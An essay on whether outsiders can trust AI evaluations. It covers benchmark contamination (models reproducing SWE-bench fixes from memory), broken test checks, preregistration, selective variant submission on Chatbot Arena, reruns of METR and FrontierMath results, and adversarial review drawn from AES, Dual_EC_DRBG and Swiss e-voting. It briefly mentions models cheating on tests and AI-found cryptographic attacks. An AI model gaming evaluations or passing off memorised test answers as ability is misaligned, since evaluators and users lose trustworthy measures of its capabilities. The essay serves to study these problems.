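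OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the task didn't, such as a particular function name. In another 26, they checked for features missing from the description. A model that had never seen the answers would fail most of the 82, which make up 16% of the benchmark. A score much above 84% would therefore have been a reason to suspect that a model had seen the answers, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

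OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID.

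This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the test. It does not show how many points the models gained as a result, and OpenAI did not give an estimate. But skeptics can verify OpenAI's claims about the faulty checks themselves, because the problems are public.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some checks were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the errors could raise or lower scores.

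A test can remain useful after it is published. Researchers have built new versions of two old image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) reports that models' scores on the old tests were closely related to their scores on the new ones, even after decades of reuse. Those image models mostly did not learn from the open web, so the result may not hold for language models. But an evaluator who suspects that a language model has seen the test can use the same method to write new tasks and check whether scores fall.

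### Secret tests have to be taken on trust

A held-out test avoids much of this, but outsiders cannot check its questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) notes that Epoch AI corrected some FrontierMath questions after an internal review found errors. If the questions had been public, outside mathematicians could have found those errors earlier.

Private testers may also be biased without knowing it. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, were concerned about companies that sell training data to developers and then rank the developers' models. They simulated two such companies, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human staff. They trained a copy of the same small model on each company's answers, then had each company judge both copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred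 that same copy 39% of the time. The gap suggests that judges favor models that learned from them, even when everyone acts in good faith. But Bansal and Maini calculated a bias for each judge (about 13% and 11%) from the same gap of 93 votes, so the experiment cannot show which judge was more biased. The result also may not apply to human staff.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of leak and concludes that a private held-out test deals with only one. For example, a model with internet access might still look up an answer during the test. An evaluator that uses a developer's API also reveals the questions to the developer, so it needs a promise that the developer won't keep them. Researchers have designed a way to test a model on encrypted questions, but computing on encrypted data is very slow and probably impractical for frontier models today.

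Partial disclosure can help both a test's critics and people who want to game it. METR publishes the topic of each task in its time-horizon suite. *How to game the METR plot* used this information to show that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The same post warned that a developer could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR was still right to publish them, because readers should know when a test depends on so few tasks.

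Evaluators can often publish how a test works and keep only the questions secret. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) did this for software that picks out names in text. They released the testing software and the overall findings but protected the underlying data so that the test would stay useful for other products.

### When details are dangerous

Evaluators should withhold some details, even from readers who have good reasons to ask, because those details could help someone cause serious harm. For example, the answer key for a test about making a pathogen could amount to instructions that experts have checked, and a hacking test may produce a working attack on software that millions of people use.

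The two cases differ in how long the details must stay secret. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have had time to update, the attack is much less dangerous, so an evaluator can promise to publish the details by a certain date. Biological instructions do not become less dangerous in this way, so the evaluator may never be able to release them.

An evaluator may withhold hazardous details, but it should still show how good the test was. Without printing any questions, it can say how many it asked, who wrote them, how human experts did and how many times it ran the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, because many existing reports give outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers'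 reports with this standard and notes that developers already share many details with government institutes. It argues that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

Withholding the result itself is harder to justify. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic's system card for the model mentioned several tests from which the company had learned a lot but whose results it would not share. A score rarely helps an attacker much, although it might show which model to try, which is a reason to delay publication until safeguards are in place. If developers decided what stays secret, they could call any embarrassing result hazardous, so someone without a stake in the result should decide.

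### How outsiders can check a secret test

The easiest step is to publish a few sample tasks. They show what kind of work the test involves, but not that the other tasks are as good, since an evaluator will choose its best ones. It is much better for an outsider to choose the sample at random. A random sample of 20 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would have had less than a 3% chance of missing all 82 faulty ones. The outsider would still have needed reviewers careful enough to notice the faults.

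A random split also helps to detect leaks. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that test builders set aside a random portion of the questions and release them separately. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the reserved ones, by more than chance would explain, it has probably seen the public ones. The paper also recommends a "canary", a unique string in the test files that developers can use to filter them out of training data. A model that recites the canary has almost certainly trained on text that contained it, but one that can't may still have seen a copy of the questions without the string.

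Evaluators can also release tasks after they stop using them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam whose tasks stay sealed until developers have submitted their models and the organizers have run every model in the same way. The organizers then release everything. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the old results, which they can't do with a permanently private test. But the release may come too late to affect a decision about the model, and it doesn't prove that the next set of tasks is any better. The organizers also have to pay for new tasks each time.

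A skeptic might suspect that the evaluator improved the tasks before releasing them. A cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint for a file, can rule this out:

1. Before testing, the evaluator puts the tasks, answers and scoring code in a file, along with a long random string so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
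3. It publishes the 64 characters somewhere that it cannot change or backdate them.
4. When it retires the tasks, it releases the file. Anyone can compute the hash and see whether it matches.

A match between a file and its published hash proves that the file existed in exactly that form before the test, but not that the tasks were good, that the evaluator used them, or that the developer hadn't seen them. An evaluator could also publish hashes for ten files and later reveal only the one that suited it, so it should number its hashes and account for all of them. If it hashes each task separately, it can let an outsider inspect one task without exposing the others.

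For material that can never become public, the best option is to have a panel that includes critics read all of it at a secure site. The evaluator and its critics would each choose some of the members, who would publish their conclusions and any disagreements, leaving out only hazardous details. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a partial precedent. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public was missing. When Anthropic revised a later report, METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

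A mixed panel that included hostile critics of Anthropic would be more convincing than METR, which is not a hostile critic. If people with a reason to object read the secret material and found nothing seriously wrong, that would be good evidence that it has no serious flaws. But they might lack the time or expertise to find a subtle mistake, and they could not judge a document they never received.

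An evaluator with excellent tasks could still choose its analysis after seeing the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, warn that the conclusions of one common kind of benchmark audit can be "silently manufactured". The usual remedy is to register the plan in advance. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and scoring scripts before the main data collection. The researchers used git, a tool that records changes to files, so that any later edit would be visible. If they found a mistake in the plan, they left the original in place. But the owner of a git record can rewrite it, so an outsider should hold a dated copy.

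Registration proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the plan was good or that the evaluator hadn't already run the test in secret. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to address the problem of secret testing. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, then registered the full plan on March 25, 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. They later tested six models released after that date. This approach would suit AI evaluators because they could register a plan for each developer's next model without revealing that they were already testing one. An evaluator with early access would have to register before that access began.

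The evaluator should also register a commitment to publish all results, whatever they are, by a set date. Otherwise it could run ten tests and report only three. The developer would have to agree to this in the contract, with an exception for hazardous details. A deadline can't force publication, but outsiders would notice if a report never appeared or if an institute stopped publishing altogether, as the US government's CAISSI (formerly CAISI) did.

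Few evaluators seem to register anything yet. Reuel and colleagues found no registration link for any of their 635 benchmarks, though their method would have missed some. A fixed plan may fail when a model does something unexpected, such as cheating in a new way. The evaluator can then report the planned analysis first and label any other analysis as a later addition. METR did something close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol when it told readers which of its three estimates came from its standard rule.

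## Can outsiders reproduce an evaluator's results?

When an evaluator publishes its methods and data, outsiders can try to get the same result. They can reanalyze the evaluator's own records, rerun the same test on the same model, or test the same claim with a different method, such as watching programmers use a model at work instead of giving it programming puzzles.

| Check | Doubts it can remove | What it can miss |
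|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The evaluator miscalculated, or chose the statistical method that gave the most striking answer | Bad tasks, and runs that the evaluator left out of its records |
| Rerun | The evaluator was lucky, invented data or set up the test wrongly | Bad tasks, which both teams used |
| Different method | The result depends on the quirks of one test | Which method is at fault, if the two disagree |

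Rerunning a benchmark can reproduce its errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update to the FrontierMath benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Even a careful rerun of the old version would have repeated its mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board after the update, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore mattered less to a customer choosing between two models than to a regulator using a fixed score threshold.

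### Why a rerun may not match

Outsiders often cannot get the model the evaluator tested. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize, which makes puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 76% on one set of puzzles and 88% with more computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model and that customers could not use as much computing power per question. All four scores may be accurate, but a reader who saw only the name "o3" would think someone had made a mistake.

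A model can also give different answers to the same question. Setting its temperature to zero makes the answers more consistent, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government testing institutes wrote, warns that answers still vary. One cause is how the provider groups requests from different customers. The same model may also have materially different capabilities when different providers serve it.

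Sometimes a model returns no answer. When ARC Prize ran the public o3 at its high setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%. Answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first, so 82% was probably far too high, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a similar problem with xAI's Grok 4, which scored 2% on the hardest problems. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark these as wrong. A second team with a better connection might have reported a higher score.

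More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but they cost money. METR allowed GPT-5 up to 16 million tokens for each attempt at a task. A thousand attempts that all reached this limit would use 16 billion tokens, which would cost $32,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. A developer can easily afford that, but it may be too expensive for an academic who only wants to check someone else's result.

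Teams also differ in how well they bring out a model's abilities. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested AI agents on robot tasks, such as preparing a lunch box. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 tests with OpenAI's agent software, Codex, but 22% with Anthropic's Claude Code. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether METR, which mostly uses its own simple software, underestimates models for the same reason. METR checked this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It resampled its data many times, and Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex beat it in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that METR had not handicapped those two models on its own tasks, but the robot result is a reason to repeat the check for other models and tests.

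### How much chance can explain

Suppose a model passes half of the 200 independent tasks in a test. The standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be off by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If a second evaluator writes 200 different tasks of the same kind, the model's score on those will have about the same standard error. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. Differences of up to nearly 10 points (1.96 times this) are within the usual 95% range, so one evaluator could report 46% and the other 54% even if neither made a mistake.

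Two evaluators who use the same 200 tasks should agree more closely than two who each draw their own, because neither can end up with an easier set. The remaining difference comes from variation in the model's answers, and each evaluator can reduce its effect by running every task several times. But repeated runs don't show whether the 200 tasks were typical. Checking that requires more tasks, and halving the standard error requires four times as many.

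Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If the 200 tasks were 50 groups of four near-copies, the standard error would be about 7 points instead of 3.5.

Chance becomes more of a problem when someone can choose which result to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with an independent standard error of 3.5 points, and publishes only the best score. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer gains about 5.4 points. With 27 variants, it would gain about 7. The gain is smaller if all the variants attempt the same tasks, because their scores then share some of the same random error. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the gain, on average.

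### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking run by LMArena, lets anyone type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few developers had tested many variants privately and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

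Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. They argued that developers could use this data to tailor models to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

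LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena had room for, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also argued that the training experiment did not show what would happen on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. LMArena objected to a graph that showed gains of more than 100 points from private testing, because the graph came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Under the standard formula for such scores, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

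LMArena is right that a variant that won because of a few generous voters will lose its advantage as new people vote. But new votes don't cancel the advantage of picking, from 27 variants, the one that Arena voters like best, which may not be the most useful or accurate. The independent developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's response skipped the point he found most interesting, that developers could quietly discard the scores of every variant but the best. With those scores, the public could have seen how well Meta's variants usually did, as well as how well the best one did.

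Both sides had something at stake. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its main product. The study's main recommendation, that LMArena permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits, has merit whether or not readers trust either side. LMArena promised only that if a developer tests more than ten variants at once, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on that score, but the other variants' scores stay hidden, and a developer that tests ten or fewer variants avoids the label.

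### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI tested the public o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, and it scored around 10%, according to TechRepublic, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The standard error was about 3 points for OpenAI's score and 2 for Epoch AI's, so a 15-point difference is roughly four times what chance would typically produce.

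Epoch AI gave three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power, or the problem sets might have mattered, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed, as OpenAI told ARC Prize. With so many differences, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each one mattered. Running the public model on the original 180 problems would have shown the effect of the problem set, but only OpenAI had the December model and its software.

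Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini had each included two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. This helps explain the gap, since Epoch AI's results, including its score of 11% for o3-mini, roughly agree with OpenAI's lower figures. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance from the model. The higher score may have been a real achievement, but customers could not buy that performance, and OpenAI should have made that clear wherever it used the number.

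Epoch AI also changes its own benchmark. In November 2025, it raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out, then reran some of the best models. It gave the benchmark a new version number and recorded the change publicly, so careful readers can avoid comparing old scores with new ones.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

Government institutes have run three joint exercises to find out how much such choices matter. The first, in late 2024, should have been easy, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, on the same three public benchmarks. Their experts also met every week, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Even so, TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that the exercise drew attention to how minor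 differences in method could affect the results. Evaluators who don't coordinate should expect larger discrepancies.

The second exercise covered ten languages and relied more on judgment. Korea AISI reported that scoring was inherently subjective, translation was imperfect and automatic grading had limits. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether an answer was harmful even if the model gave them the same text.

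*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which included a detailed study of hacking tests. The institutes ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles and varied the settings. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 57%, solving them on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. A team that tried each puzzle once could have classed many of them as either solved or too hard. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five attempts may be reasonable for similar tests.

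Most settings mattered less than the institutes expected. One model's average score on the easier puzzles dropped from 67.5% to 62.0% with a different prompt. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. Extra tokens did help in AISI's other hacking exercise, so their effect probably depends on the model and the puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate most. If that is typical, a skeptic learns more from a second test with different tasks than from rerunning the first.

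The exercise is limited evidence about whether separate teams agree. It covered only two models, and the report identifies them by letter, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results.

### The July 2026 guidance and Inspect

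The same network of institutes published its best-practice guidance in July 2026. It asks evaluators to do the following:

- Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions, then use a completely separate set for the final score.
- Run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
- Keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code.
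- Compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large discrepancies.

Keeping the final questions separate prevents evaluators from tuning their methods to them, but it makes the final score less precise, especially for small tests. In their guidance, the institutes suggest reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a rule of thumb. With 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points. An evaluator with few questions should probably write more before starting.

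An evaluator can catch a broken setup by comparing its results with the developer's scores, but this can also introduce bias. If it looks for mistakes only when the scores differ, it will miss errors that make them match. It should check a random sample of its runs whatever the score.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, although it states that many of its practices still apply. This is a serious gap because some of the most important results about frontier models come from these tests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will turn to agents next.

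The guidance recommends standard software, including Singapore's Moonshot and Inspect, a free framework from AISI. An evaluator using Inspect writes the tasks, the agent and the scoring rules as separate parts. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and logs what happens. Another team can change one part, such as the agent, without changing the rest. METR did this when it ran Claude Code and Codex on its tasks, using versions that already existed for Inspect. Epoch AI also uses Inspect for FrontierMath and lets readers browse the logs for its public questions.

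Sharing software makes it easier to find out why two results differ. However, a bug in Inspect could lead every team that uses it to the same wrong answer. Evaluators could guard against this by checking their most important results with different software. Outsiders may also need a withdrawn model or private test questions, which Inspect cannot supply.

### Attempts to check METR's time horizons

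METR publishes the results of individual runs, so outsiders can reanalyze its time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did this for 228 tasks and 26 models. They reproduced METR's graph of rapid progress and did not dispute that time horizons had grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian did find a better way to estimate the individual points. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's did. A skeptic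 can conclude that METR did not invent the trend, but that equal steps on its graph do not always represent equal progress.

METR has also checked its own work. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's formula, and fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable formulas on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. One experiment treated every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved. The model's time horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this change should have made it look better. The original curve was flatter to allow for a few failures on easy tasks, which also raised its predicted success rate on very long ones.

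The estimate also depended heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could have explained the drop, but Anthropic said the model had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were probably real. Most of the alternative results stayed within METR's original margin of error, which was often a factor of two in each direction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticizes margins this wide for failing to separate models that are obviously different, such as GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

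Outsiders cannot rerun METR's whole test, because only 34 of the 228 tasks are public. METR's two data releases aren't independent replications of each other either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 155 tasks, which is most of the 170 in the first release.

The remaining option is to apply METR's approach to new tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) does so with problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. METR's formula and a rival one produced nearly the same ranking of models. This suggests the approach works outside METR's own suite. However, both rankings came from the same puzzle results, so they do not confirm METR's figures for software tasks.

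METR could invite a second team to run METR's private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, using the second team's own agent software. The two teams should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result. Otherwise, since METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 to 40 hours, the second team could get 35 hours and still claim to have confirmed the result.

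## How can hostile experts be given a real part in testing?

A second team that reruns a test may not look very hard for mistakes, but a hostile expert will, because finding one would be a victory. If people who wanted to break a claim had everything they needed and still failed, a skeptic can have some confidence in the claim without trusting the evaluator or the developer. The skeptic only has to believe that the attackers were skilled and wanted to win.

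Suppose a claim has a serious flaw and each competent attacker has a 20% chance of finding it. One attacker will probably miss it, but ten independent attackers will all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If ten find nothing, a skeptic who initially saw a 50% chance of a flaw should lower that estimate to about 10%. This reasoning only works if the attackers had a fair chance to look and could tell people what they found.

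| What attackers need | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full specification | They waste their effort guessing how the system works |
| Enough time | They find only the obvious flaws |
| A reward, in money or reputation | The best people work on something else |
| Freedom to publish | Someone finds a flaw and has to keep quiet |
| An organizer who must respond | Someone publishes a flaw and nothing changes |

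### AES and Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST, the US standards agency, has run one of the most successful public tests in computer security, but it has also ignored what outsiders found. In 1997, it invited cryptographers from any country to design a new cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The fifteen designs that entered were all public, and the rival teams had a motive to attack one another's work. At the first conference, a group that included designers of two competing ciphers showed how to break Deutsche Telekom's entry. After two more years of attacks, NIST picked a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Choosing a foreign design also made it harder to suspect American spies of planting a weakness.

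*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes assessments by outside experts. One of them, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, called the development of AES a prime example of an open and transparent process. But NIST had asked for the review because of a case that went much worse, Dual_EC_DRBG.

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four methods for generating random-looking numbers in a standard that NIST published in 2006. Encryption software uses such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can defeat most of the encryption. The method relied on two public constants, P and Q. NIST let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, supply both constants.

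P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. The generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, then uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose whoever supplied P and Q first chose a number d and set P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying every possible value of the few missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d then gives sP, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and so reveals the generator's next secret number and everything it will produce afterward. Nobody knows a practical way to work out d from P and Q alone, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has this trapdoor.

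Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, and in 2006 others showed that the output failed statistical tests for randomness. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the review, wrote that either discovery should have led NIST to drop the method. Both times NIST deferred to the NSA, partly because it had no elliptic curve expert of its own. Discarding more digits would have fixed the randomness problem and, as people later realized, closed the trapdoor too. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG only in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about an NSA program to put weaknesses into commercial encryption. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had honestly believed there wasn't one.

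The outsiders had done their job, but NIST had no duty to act on what they found. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to adopt a method that could have one. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they let a developer choose which version of a model to submit, then defend the test by saying that nobody has shown any tampering.

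NIST took Dual_EC_DRBG out of its draft standard in April 2014. NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to hold open competitions where experts had not agreed on the best method. It put another $6 million into its cryptography-related work. It also planned an appeals process, but appeals would cover only whether NIST had followed its procedures, so a critic with a mathematical objection could not use them. The reviewers had also wanted NIST to respond individually to every comment, but its list of reforms did not include this.

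### HAWK survived two years and then fell in 60 hours

NIST is looking for more digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message, that quantum computers could not break. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. Then, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack. It took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in model usage. The expected work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would take away much of its appeal.

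Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic benefits when its models look powerful, but it released code that demonstrates the attack, so others could check the result themselves.

A critic could reasonably say that two years of open review had given people false confidence in HAWK. Finding no flaw is weak evidence of security when attackers are about to get much better. There had also been warnings. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human also reached similar results later that week. Organizers should therefore publish how far the failed attacks got, as well as how many there were.

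AES has held up better. Mythos Preview also made a type of attack 200 to 800 times faster against a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Even the faster attack is completely impractical, and the full cipher remains unbroken after 25 years.

Evaluators could put an expiry date on claims that have survived an attack, then attack them again when a much stronger AI model comes out. They would need to set aside time to check the results. Anthropic wrote that the model needed a week to discover the AES attack, while two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence that it was correct.

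### The Swiss Post test of 2019

Swiss law required Swiss Post, the national postal service, to publish the source code of its new internet voting system. The federal and cantonal governments also wanted a public hacking test, which ran for four weeks from February 25, 2019. Swiss Post offered up to 50,000 francs for a single finding. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), 3,186 people registered and 80 submitted a total of 173 reports. Nobody broke into the system or changed a vote. The organizers accepted 16 reports, all about departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total.

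Taken alone, these results suggested that the system was in good shape. But people who wanted to read the source code had to accept Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. It barred them from doing anything intended to hurt the owners' reputation, and from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it, so each new message could restart the wait. It also excluded people acting as employees, which presumably ruled out academics working for their universities.

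Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague refused these terms and worked from a leaked copy. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes several ways to alter votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was honest. One resembled the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG. The system did not require proof that its operators had generated certain parameters at random, so whoever ran one of the servers that shuffled the votes could know a secret that let them swap votes.

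The Chancellery acknowledged in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not meet the legal requirements, and told Swiss Post to reconsider its access terms. Outside researchers found three serious flaws in all. One also affected the system that some cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May vote. None of the three counted in the test's results, because the researchers had found them by studying the code and documents rather than by attacking the test system.

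In PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, Lewis said that agreeing to the terms would have been unethical. Her description of such tests, which gave the article its title, is a fair objection to any contest in which the organizer decides what counts. Still, the test did some good. The Swiss Federal Chancellery suspected that the publicity had encouraged more people to examine the code. Haines and colleagues credited their discoveries to the Swiss rule that anyone could study the code and publish the results.

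The rules that followed strengthened this right. Switzerland's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* requires the code to be available free and without registration, and allows anyone to publish flaws. The code's owner can ask researchers to wait before publishing but can't take legal action against those who refuse, unless they use the code commercially or in a real system. The ordinance also requires cantons to publish known flaws and the instructions that experts need to run the system themselves. The federal government now commissions the official examinations, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, and cantons must offer a permanent bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws.

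In the July 2026 test, testers submitted 85 reports and Swiss Post confirmed six. Dauner (2026) wrote in *Hacker test passed* that one of the six was of high severity, though it threatened only the availability of the voting server, and that Swiss Post paid about 38,000 francs. Even a good test covers only part of an election. In March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count some online votes. Swissinfo reported that officials blamed a USB stick used for decryption and said Swiss Post's system was not involved.

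### Legal protection for AI's critics

People who attack AI models usually have no such legal right. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed a "safe harbor", under which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that the terms of service for popular models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta often prohibited research on the models' vulnerabilities. In a brief for Stanford HAI, Longpre and colleagues explained that none of the seven developers they assessed fully protected outside researchers. The promise about accounts may matter as much as the one about lawsuits, since a developer can end a research project by closing an account.

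In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs, and a center that would pass reports to every developer whose model might be affected. The center would address a problem that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised at a workshop covered by Stanford HAI. Researchers don't know whom to tell when a flaw in one company's model also affects products that other companies have built on it.

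At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a similar plan that includes a process for settling disputes. Such a process would be useful because developers and critics often disagree about whether a model's behavior is a flaw. Swiss Post's 2019 terms let the owners decide what counted as a flaw "at their sole discretion".

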